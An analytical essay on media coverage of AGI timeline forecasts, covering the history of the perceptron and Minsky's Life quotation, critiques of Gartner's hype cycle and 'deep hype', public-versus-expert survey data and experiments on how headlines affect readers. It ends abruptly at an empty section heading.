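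Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots, to explain or replace words such as "reason" and "understand", because the public takes them to mean what they mean for people. Wilson also advises setting realistic expectations, recalling the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and suggests talking about quieter successes such as spam filters and searchable old texts. Wilson also recommends that researchers be ready to discuss the field's ethical failures and say what should have happened instead.

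Wilson presents no experiments and admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. He also gives little advice on how to phrase a date. A "realistic" forecast is not always a more modest one. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress, so a researcher who plays down a forecast out of caution could leave readers worse informed. Explaining what one means by AGI avoids that risk and would have prevented several of the mix-ups between AGI and superintelligence.

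Reporters have a longer list of things to avoid. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, illustrate each one with an example from the press. They drew the list from more than 50 articles in five publications, including The New York Times and the Financial Times, as they explain in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. Several of the pitfalls apply directly to forecasts:

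- making claims about future progress without evidence
- treating company spokespeople as neutral
- repeating a company's publicity language
- leaving limitations until the end of the article
- presenting critics as "skeptics" who can't see AI's potential

Kapoor also wrote a similar guide with two journalists for the Columbia Journalism Review. In that guide, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane complains that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer has said, according to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*. Garance Burke, who worked on the Associated Press guidelines for covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask whether a system works and who is making money from it. The second question suits AGI forecasts well. The first can't be answered because AGI doesn't exist yet, so a reporter could instead ask what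 the speaker predicted last time.

Stock caveats are a weaker remedy. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed" can leave readers too confident in the result, because they don't explain what is uncertain about it. "Not all experts agree" has the same weakness in a story about AGI. Readers learn more when told that one expert expects AGI in 2028, another expects it in 2050, and the two define AGI differently.

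The checklist is sensible, but it rests on Kapoor and Narayanan's judgement. They did not choose their articles at random, so it can't show how common each pitfall is, and they did not test whether reporters who use it write more accurate stories. An editor could test this by giving the checklist to half the reporters on a technology desk and asking outsiders to score everyone's articles for accuracy.

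One of their examples also shows that such a checklist can't establish whether a prediction will come true. They quoted a 2021 New York Times article which said that chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational" as an unjustified claim about the future. They were right that the writer had given no evidence, but ChatGPT came out two months after they published the checklist.

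## Whether technology promises follow a hype cycle

In July 1958, long before the chatbot article that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised, the New York Times reported that the US Navy had unveiled the "embryo" of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Little more than a decade later, American funding for that kind of research had almost disappeared. Many people call such a rise and fall a hype cycle, and believe that new technologies generally follow one. If they are right, readers could judge today's AGI forecasts partly by working out where AI is in the cycle.

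### The Navy's perceptron, 1958

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the computer, which he called the perceptron. It was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns from examples. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer at a press event in Washington. The simulation had to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

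Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) explains why this result was modest. The simulated perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped and took no account of shape. If squares and triangles of about the same size had appeared at random on either side, it could not have told them apart.

The Times reported that the Navy "expects" the machine to be able to reproduce itself and be conscious. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* instead attributes a version of the claim to Rosenblatt, who reportedly said that "it would be possible to build brains" that did both. These claims differ because someone can think a conscious machine is possible without expecting this project to produce one.

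Rosenblatt (1958) explained his plans more clearly in an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer. He thought a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He thought automatic speech translation was one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and suggested that perceptrons might eventually help to land aircraft or explore space. He did not list reproduction or consciousness among the applications. He added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that components had to become far cheaper, and that practical uses would not come soon. He wrote that the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

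The Times's first report said that later perceptrons would translate speech instantly, but did not indicate that this was a distant goal. Its second report, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates to 13 July, was better because it named Rosenblatt as the source of the predictions and mentioned that he considered translation a difficult step.

Still, some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself. He began his own article by announcing the imminent "birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". In 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was capable of "having original ideas", a claim at least as strong as that of The New Yorker, which had credited it with "what amounts to original thought".

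Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about an Oklahoma headline that mentioned a Frankenstein monster. But his funders had wanted publicity. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases "to continue to get public support".

### Minsky in Life magazine, 1970

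Twelve years later Marvin Minsky, the perceptron's best-known critic, had his own dispute with the press. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long article in Life magazine, quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes, then teach itself until it reached genius level a few months later. The forecast ran from late 1973 to late 1978, counting from the issue of 20 November.

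Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the evidence. One historian reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project described in the article, said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said his laboratory had never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, who described watching it push a ramp against a platform, roll up the ramp and knock off a block.

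The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It says Shakey could work on the Moon for months with the right equipment, but according to another historian the robot could barely move down a straight corridor.

Other evidence is less helpful to Minsky. Charles Rosen, who also led the robot project, told Olazaran that the article contained "much rubbish" but described Shakey "pretty well", and he recalled that the writer had interviewed Minsky. Minsky had also published optimistic forecasts under his own name. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, though that is much longer than three to eight years. He later said that at the time he had expected an intelligent machine in anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for that wider range is from 1981, and he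 did not find the rebuttal.

Without a recording or the rebuttal, nobody can settle what Minsky said. Writers who use the quotation should attribute it to Life and mention the denial. They should be just as careful with the article's other striking line from Minsky, that computers "might decide to keep us as pets".

Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers and reported that many thought it "somewhat wishful" and wanted to allow 15 years, but that all of them expected such a machine. A 1972 survey suggests that the field was more doubtful than they were, and that Minsky was not speaking for his colleagues even if he did say three to eight years. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, only 27% thought computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

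Even a genuine quotation can be hard to interpret. Writers often repeat the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Simon was using the economic idea of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines are least superior, even if machines are better at everything. He may have meant just what the short quotation suggests.

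### Gartner's hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time, with five stages:

- The innovation trigger is a breakthrough or demonstration that attracts attention, often before there is anything to buy.
- At the peak of inflated expectations, publicity runs far ahead of results and companies buy in because they are afraid of missing out.
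- In the trough of disillusionment, early buyers find that the technology does less than they had hoped. Coverage turns negative or dries up, and some suppliers fail.
- On the slope of enlightenment, the technology becomes more reliable and users learn where it helps.
- On the plateau of productivity, use becomes routine and expectations settle near the technology's real value.

*A model for picking technology winners?*, which discusses a book by Fenn and Mark Raskino, attributes the trough to early adopters, who buy because of publicity and industry gossip. Gartner presents the curve as a guide to when to invest. A client who likes risk might invest early, while a more cautious one would wait for a sound cost-benefit analysis.

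The hype cycle curve combines two older ideas. One is excitement that rises and then falls. The other is the S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Added together, they produce a hump followed by a gentler climb. But excitement and performance have no common unit, so it is unclear what the height of the combined curve measures.

### How well the curve fits

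Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined how Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009 treated 46 technologies. They compared the reports with the number of news articles and online searches about three of these technologies: tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they had to "strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and urged the company to base it on a mathematical model.

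Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could still study peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. Martin Steinert worked on both papers, which seem to use the same energy data, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

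Seven years is also a short period for such a test. Gartner expects some technologies to take more than ten years to reach the plateau, so incomplete cycles in these data would be weak evidence against the curve. Inconsistencies in how Gartner placed the technologies are harder to excuse.

The hype cycle is likely to fit poorly, because nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about a technology in its first year, 400 in the second and 250 in the third. An analyst might reasonably say that interest has peaked, but if newspapers print 900 articles in the fourth year, the second year was not the peak. The cycle also has no fixed length, so a recovery after two years and one after 40 would both fit it. And people tend to forget the technologies that never recovered, which makes recovery seem more common than it is.

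AI has had more than one peak. Muehlhauser dates the first to between 1956 and 1973, when some researchers thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. The next, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Some of these were already paying for themselves, and by 1986 one was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. On Gartner's curve, such routine usefulness should come after the trough, but some expert systems reached it during the boom.

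Even with decades of hindsight, historians don't agree on where the troughs were. Some start the first AI winter in about 1973. A standard textbook calls 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality", while Nils Nilsson, who also worked on Shakey, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". It is much harder for an analyst to place AI on the curve while events are still unfolding.

### AI coverage since 2022

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 looks like the trigger of a hype cycle, and the excitement that followed looks like a climb towards its peak. The trough is harder to find. In January 2026 newspapers reported that AGI was running late, and in May Fortune wrote that AI might be "kind of a bust". By September the news was about AI leaders who wanted to slow development because they considered it dangerous. A reader relying on headlines could have placed AI in the trough in May and near a peak in September.

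Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a high expectation. Someone who fears superintelligence expects AI to be extremely capable and to do terrible harm. A count of articles would not distinguish that fear from enthusiasm. The count might also keep rising because more people use AI, whatever they expect from it.

AGI fits the curve even less well than chatbots do. In Gartner's account, disillusionment sets in when early buyers try a product and it disappoints them, but nobody has been able to buy AGI. Coverage of chatbots could go through a full cycle while coverage of AGI forecasts followed a different pattern. To test either, researchers would have to define a peak and a trough in advance and track the number and tone of articles every month. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about timelines, because editors can lose interest in a technology while it is improving quickly.

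### How promises attract money and allies

In the hype cycle model, expectations are mainly a reaction to technology. Sociologists of expectations think that expectations also help create technology, so a technology may arrive partly because people expected it. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente set out this approach in a 2006 review. A promise attracts money and gives people with different interests a shared goal. Once funders have accepted the promise, researchers have to try to deliver it. Competitors join in because they don't want to fall behind, and support for other approaches becomes harder to get.

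Moore's law is the usual example of a prediction that came true partly because people acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers came to plan around that rate because they assumed their competitors would meet it.

The review also discusses the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who promote or use a technology are often more certain about it than its builders, who know its faults. This could help explain why news coverage drops researchers' hedges. How the idea applies to the heads of AI companies is less clear, because they both build and promote the technology.

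The perceptron's history fits the idea that promises attract allies. Minsky recalled that there were "maybe thousands" of neural network projects by the early 1960s. But pessimistic forecasts can also affect what people build. Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to show what perceptrons could not do, partly because they thought the machines were taking money from better research. They published the results as a book in 1969, and Papert later admitted there was "some hostility" behind it. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, which made it harder to prove the pessimists wrong. The group that built Shakey had worked on neural networks before it changed direction.

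The limits that the pessimists proved for simple networks were real. Short histories often blame the collapse on Rosenblatt's exaggerated claims. Olazaran rejects this explanation, pointing out that Rosenblatt and other researchers acknowledged the limitations of their machines and sometimes stressed them.

A forecast of AGI by 2028 could likewise speed up or delay its arrival. Investors might pay for more computing power if they believed the forecast, while governments might restrict development. The AI Futures Project hopes for a slowdown and, Axios reported, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed, the team's forecasts of fast progress would seem wrong because people had taken them seriously. They would not necessarily be wrong, though, because they now assume no such slowdown.

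### "Deep hype" about AGI

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI escapes the usual hype cycle because its promises have no deadline. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people will soon be able to try, while "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Because nobody can check that promise now, the excitement can last through repeated rounds of investment.

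The process starts with uncertainty about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Company leaders and investors fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from science and technology. These attract venture capitalists, who back risky young companies in the hope of enormous returns and so have a reason to encourage big promises. Their money helps pay for real products, and the success of ChatGPT makes the promise of AGI easier to believe. Uncertainty about jobs, war and human survival then draws in governments.

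A vague promise is also easier to keep making after a disappointment. If a drug for one disease fails, its makers have little left to offer, but a company that promises general intelligence can move from chatbots to agents to scientific discovery and say that it had the same goal all along.

The evidence consists of statements and documents from people who promote AGI, and some of it fits a hype cycle well. Altman has told investors to expect returns once the technology exists, but has also said that with AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Both statements could be true, but together they cover a wide range of outcomes. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI in terms of at least $100 billion in profits, which is not directly connected to what a machine can do.

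The evidence about dates is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but presents the paper as theoretical and does not compare forecast dates with funding dates. The paper's list of predictions includes Altman on superintelligence, Amodei on powerful AI and Hassabis on AGI. Some of the apparent change therefore comes from comparing different people's predictions about different things, a mistake that many news reports also make.

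Shane Legg's forecast, also on the list, is a counterexample. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in January 2026 he gave the same odds and year for "minimal AGI". He may have changed his definition a little, but the date has stayed the same for 15 years while investment in AI has grown enormously.

The account of 2023 also contains a factual error. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a US Senate hearing on 16 May, but the letter was dated 22 March, almost eight weeks before the hearing. The order matters in an argument about how such events built up public alarm.

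The idea of deep hype fits undated promises of a transformed world better than forecasts with dates and definitions. Amodei, for example, predicted how much code AI would be writing within six months, and the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025 soon after the year ended.

Even a complete account of why people make a forecast can't show that the forecast is false. It can only show how much their word is worth as evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and then the head of an AI company predicts it. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when AGI was that close and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's new odds are:

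(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.90 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.28

The executive's prediction raises the chance that AGI is near only from 20% to about 22%. A forecaster with nothing to sell might make the same prediction 60% of the time if AGI is near and 20% of the time if it is far away. That forecaster's prediction would raise the chance to 43%. A reader who suspects hype has good reason to stay near 20%, but has reason to go lower only if the executive is more likely to predict AGI when it is far away than when it is near.

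A technology that is overhyped at first can still succeed later. Rosenblatt's backers wanted publicity for his perceptron, an early neural network, and several newspapers exaggerated what it could do. But neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, as he had hoped.

### Effects on policy and investment

Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, which is the clearest sign that a recent AGI forecast reached a powerful reader. This doesn't show that he believed it or that it changed any policy, and he may have read it because he was already interested in the subject. Axios described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety, but did not say that the scenario caused the change. Kokotajlo thought the team's later proposal was worth making "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Better evidence of influence would be a decision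 that cited the scenario, or an official's account of changing position after reading it.

The effect on share prices is harder to establish. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". That Saturday, amid growing calls for a slowdown, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate, and Musk and Altman agreed with him. Shares in AI chipmakers fell, but on Monday Microsoft, Google and Meta rose more than 2%. *Fear of AI Destroying Humanity Cause Certain Stocks to Skyrocket* (Landymore, 2026) covered this in Futurism, relying on a Wall Street Journal report.

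A rise of 2% is not skyrocketing, and Landymore admitted in the text that the gains "may not mean much". The timing doesn't show that fear caused them either. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of lower spending rather than the danger of extinction, if they expected a slowdown to let the largest companies buy fewer chips, which would help those companies and hurt chipmakers. Landymore also wrote that investors "poured even more money" into the three companies. A higher price doesn't show that, because somebody else sells every share an investor buys on the market.

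Economists usually test such claims by estimating how a share would have moved without the news. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market and the market rises by 1.5%, a gain of 1.8% needs no special explanation. The two groups of shares moved in opposite directions that Monday, which does suggest that something specific to AI was happening. But even if investors were reacting to the weekend's news, that news was about danger and a possible slowdown, so their reaction is weak evidence about whether AGI dates affect share prices.

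Fundraising is better evidence that promises of AGI attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research, at a $300 billion valuation. If the promise of AGI was part of the pitch, investors were paying at least partly for that promise. But OpenAI also had a very popular product, and nobody can know how much it would have raised by promising only better chatbots.

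Olazaran interviewed people involved in the older cases. Yovits explained why the Navy wanted publicity, and Minsky said that neural network researchers' search for more money had helped prompt his work on the limits of perceptrons. Rosen remembered that the Life article had brought his group "a lot of notoriety", and Olazaran thought it had helped the group get funding, although he gave no figures. The interviews took place about 20 to 30 years after the events, so the memories may be unreliable. Still, interviews with OpenAI's investors, or with officials who have read *AI 2027*, could reveal reasons that can't be inferred from share prices.

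## Whether coverage makes AGI seem nearer or further than experts think

Officials and investors read much the same news as everyone else, and journalists disagree about which way it misleads them. Some think reporters lend credibility to vague predictions from people who profit from them. Others think reporters have been slow to consider that those people might be right.

### The case that coverage oversells AGI

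The technology critic Max Read thinks journalists should stop using the term AGI. In a *Q&A* (2025) with the Columbia Journalism Review, he argued that no widely accepted definition includes anything measurable, so nobody could say when AGI had arrived. Readers imagine a single moment, like Frankenstein's monster waking up, but in his view AI is already changing business and politics gradually. He also argued that columnists who treated AGI as real were doing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a favour, because the company's contract with Microsoft let it leave the partnership once its board declared AGI. He thought reporters could still call AI powerful and profitable without using the industry's word for its goal.

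In an article for Freethink, Weiss-Blatt traces much of the alarm about AI to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew around the LessWrong forum, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity where it will do the most good. She wants reporters to ask who funds warnings of catastrophe and to confront the people issuing them with their earlier statements, but she doesn't ask reporters to denounce either movement.

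A story can also make AGI seem close without mentioning it. In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser used news data up to November 2023 to show that American journalists mostly wrote just "AI", whether they meant a chatbot or something like AGI. Readers then fill in the meaning from decades of films.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, gives an example of coverage adding urgency. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and many scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no timeframe. Morris writes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines implied that extinction might be near.

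A newer example does have a date, though a loose one. Brown (2026) wrote *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* for Scripps News, and a Tallahassee television station carried it. According to its search-engine summary, people in the industry say AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". That could mean by 2030 or by 2036, and the summary gives no odds for either.

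### The case that coverage has been too slow

Shakeel Hashim made the opposite complaint in *The media reckons with AGI* at the end of 2024. He edits the AI newsletter Transformer and runs grants at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. He wrote that most journalists respond to AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and call it marketing, although people inside the companies sincerely expect to build it and independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio take the possibility seriously.

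His argument doesn't depend on AGI being close. He accepts that the forecasters could be wrong, as others have been before. But if they were right, AI could transform work, science and war, and a few companies would have made the important decisions with almost no public debate. He therefore wants newsrooms to investigate how the police and armed forces would use such systems, what would happen to inequality, and whether governments are doing enough about the risks.

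CJR quotes Ezra Klein of The New York Times, who said in 2025 that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had told him AGI was two or three years away. His colleague Kevin Roose wrote the same year that most people were underestimating AI.

Some coverage has been dismissive. *Big bang, low bar* criticises two articles from 2023: a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a Washington Post story that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". As the title suggests, a larger possible catastrophe deserves attention at a lower probability. That is a good reason to cover AGI even if its probability is only 10 or 20%, but it doesn't justify exaggerating that probability.

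Weiss-Blatt's questions about funding also apply to Hashim, who was asking for more of the journalism his own employer pays for. He disclosed this, and his argument has to be judged on its merits in any case.

### The comparison with climate change

Hashim compares AGI with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim writes that for decades afterwards journalists gave both sides equal treatment and neglected the scientific consensus, which left the public and policymakers less worried than they should have been.

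Experts have no comparable consensus on AGI timelines for reporters to neglect. Hansen was describing warming that had already begun and could be measured with thermometers, and later measurements could confirm or refute his claims. Experts on AGI disagree by decades about when it will arrive and also disagree about what counts as AGI, so reporters have no single scientific view of the date to present.

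Oil companies had a commercial reason to play down global warming, so reporters who distrusted industry statements would have moved closer to Hansen's view. The same distrust moves reporters further from warnings about AGI, because AI companies have a commercial reason to predict it. Distrust is no substitute for looking at the evidence, but it is easy to see why journalists who learned from covering global warming are suspicious of AI companies' predictions.

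The comparison with climate change holds in one respect, because a warning can deserve investigation well before experts agree. Scientific agreement about the climate was much weaker in 1988 than it later became, and newspapers that waited for it covered the problem years late.

Hashim also reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years, or by about the end of 2026. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project still placed AGI in the future, and Hassabis had recently put it two to three years away. Hashim's advice to expand coverage was sound, but a newsroom that followed it would have been wrong to print the two-year date as the likely one.

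### What the public expects

Some surveys have found that the public gives earlier dates for AGI than experts do, and others have found the reverse. One might expect earlier dates from the public if coverage makes AGI seem too near.

| Survey | Milestone | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2026 | 2061 |
| Toby Walsh, published in 2018 | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2039 | 2061 |
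| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | 50% chance that AI completes eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 |

The first two rows come from GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a survey of 2,000 Americans. Its expert figure comes from Grace's 2016 survey, which set a stricter standard. Machines had to be better than all humans at every task, not just better than the median human at almost every task. GovAI's researchers doubted that this difference could explain the 35-year gap, because a pilot study with a different definition had given similar results. Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

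Members of the public on the LEAP panel expected slower AI progress than its experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and the public's median answer was seven years later than the experts'. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040, rating its historical importance at an average of 7.25 on a ten-point scale, against 8.06 among experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The published summary doesn't give the public's forecast for when AGI will arrive.

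The questions are too different to show that Americans went from overestimating AI to underestimating it. A person can think machines will soon be clever in general without knowing how long a programming task takes. Many of LEAP's public panelists had also been especially engaged in earlier research, though the organisers reweight their answers to match the US population.

The public's AGI forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of Americans described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median forecast was two years for AGI but five for "human-level AI", although the two terms mean nearly the same thing under most definitions. The median for superintelligence was also five years. These medians exclude people who answered "never", so they are earlier than the whole sample's would be. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter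 than Donald Trump?*, slightly more people said that AI was better than humans at thinking than said it was worse. Some of those who said it was better presumably believe human-level AI already exists.

The response scale also matters. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a Swedish survey with 1,026 respondents and a response rate of 25.4%. The survey asked about timing only when respondents thought a development would happen. Its last option was "More than 20 years", so someone who expected AI to match people at every job in 2050 would have chosen the same answer as someone who expected it in 2150.

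The most widely reported polls don't ask when people expect AGI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" and only 8% "too slow". That is a judgement about how fast AI should develop, which someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away could share. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of the shortest timelines in the news come from those leaders, so readers may already be discounting them. An earlier poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) comes closer to measuring expectations. In March, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is some evidence against the idea that the press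 had led them to expect too much.

### Why a gap doesn't show that the media caused it

People get ideas about AI from films, their jobs and using chatbots, as well as from the news. People who already expect AGI soon may also choose to read more about it. And where the public and experts differ, the experts may be the ones who are wrong. In 2018 Americans' forecasts were 35 years earlier than those of AI researchers, who have since moved their forecast from 2061 to 2047.

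*Big bang, low bar* and Weiss-Blatt's article both assume that coverage shapes opinion, as most critics of the media do, but few researchers have tested this for AGI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found AGI "almost absent" from the empirical ones. Only about eight of the 251 studies (3.2%) analysed news media.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unregulated AI development. Respondents read that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few of them then thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The statement plainly didn't persuade most respondents, but the poll can't show whether it changed any minds because there was no comparison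 group that hadn't read it. Very few respondents said that either kind of AI would never be developed.

In the same poll, 86% of people who knew a lot about current AI expected developers to succeed in building expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who knew little. The first group relied more on science communicators and the second on social media, while both used traditional news. The groups also differed in education and income, so the gap in their expectations may not be due to science communicators.

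### Experiments on readers

Experiments can separate the effect of a story from differences between the people who read it and those who don't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the worry in Nature's editorial that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

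The researchers took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants saw five items about existential risk, five about immediate risks or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

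Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is the same average change as if about one reader in four had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of those tests would pass the usual threshold by chance.

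Existential headlines mostly did not reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated seriousness of immediate risks by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would describe these results better than the "do not distract" in the study's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the finding applies to individual readers and does not settle whether such stories affect what governments fund and regulate.

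None of this concerns when people expect AGI. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer. In March 2024, they told different groups of Americans that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally did not make the 2,440 participants more worried or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts, however, raised concern about unemployment from technology.

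Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than the other dates. If so, printing the earliest date could make readers take a forecast less seriously, a possibility neither Read nor Hashim had considered. But the experiment did not test credibility, and with only about 610 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A forecast that sounded absurd in early 2024 might also seem more plausible now.

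The university then muddled the result in its own publicity. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down that only the longest timeline made them significantly more anxious. The headline writer also presented the study as showing that people don't worry, when it tested whether the predicted date changes their worries.

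### The record of AGI forecasts

Sceptics often say that AGI has always been 20 years away. The usual source is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 analysis of past predictions. They found that predictions clustered at 15 to 25 years after they were made, with little difference between experts and amateurs. Their data were limited to written predictions, and people who think the date is unknowable seldom publish one.

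Twenty years is also a convenient answer. It is near enough to interest a funder and far enough away that few people will check. But a forecaster could honestly give it every year. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery with a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, however much time has already passed. The chance that it happens within 20 years is:

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%

The median is then 20 years away today, and if nothing happens it will still be 20 years away next year.

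Surveys of researchers since 2012 don't show a constant distance anyway.

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The definitions vary, but the last three rows are from the same team. The distance fell by 21 years over seven years, so researchers moved the date itself closer.

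Müller and Bostrom also asked experts for the year by which there was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the medians for their four groups fell between 2020 and 2024. It had not arrived by then, but that doesn't count as a failed forecast, since there was still a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

Even careful record-keepers can get a deadline wrong. The LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* included a forecast about small language models that would keep learning as they ran. The forecaster pointed out in a comment that the deadline, 1 February 2026, had not yet passed, and that the original post had given odds of about 75%.

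Some forecasters who expected slow progress have since revised their views. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* reports two surveys of superforecasters from 2022, before ChatGPT. One group put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043 and the other at 21% by 2050. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, assuming it came, even odds by 2047, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2047. The surveys again define AGI differently, and the earlier forecasts have not failed, since 2043 has not arrived.

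### What the progress of 2026 changes

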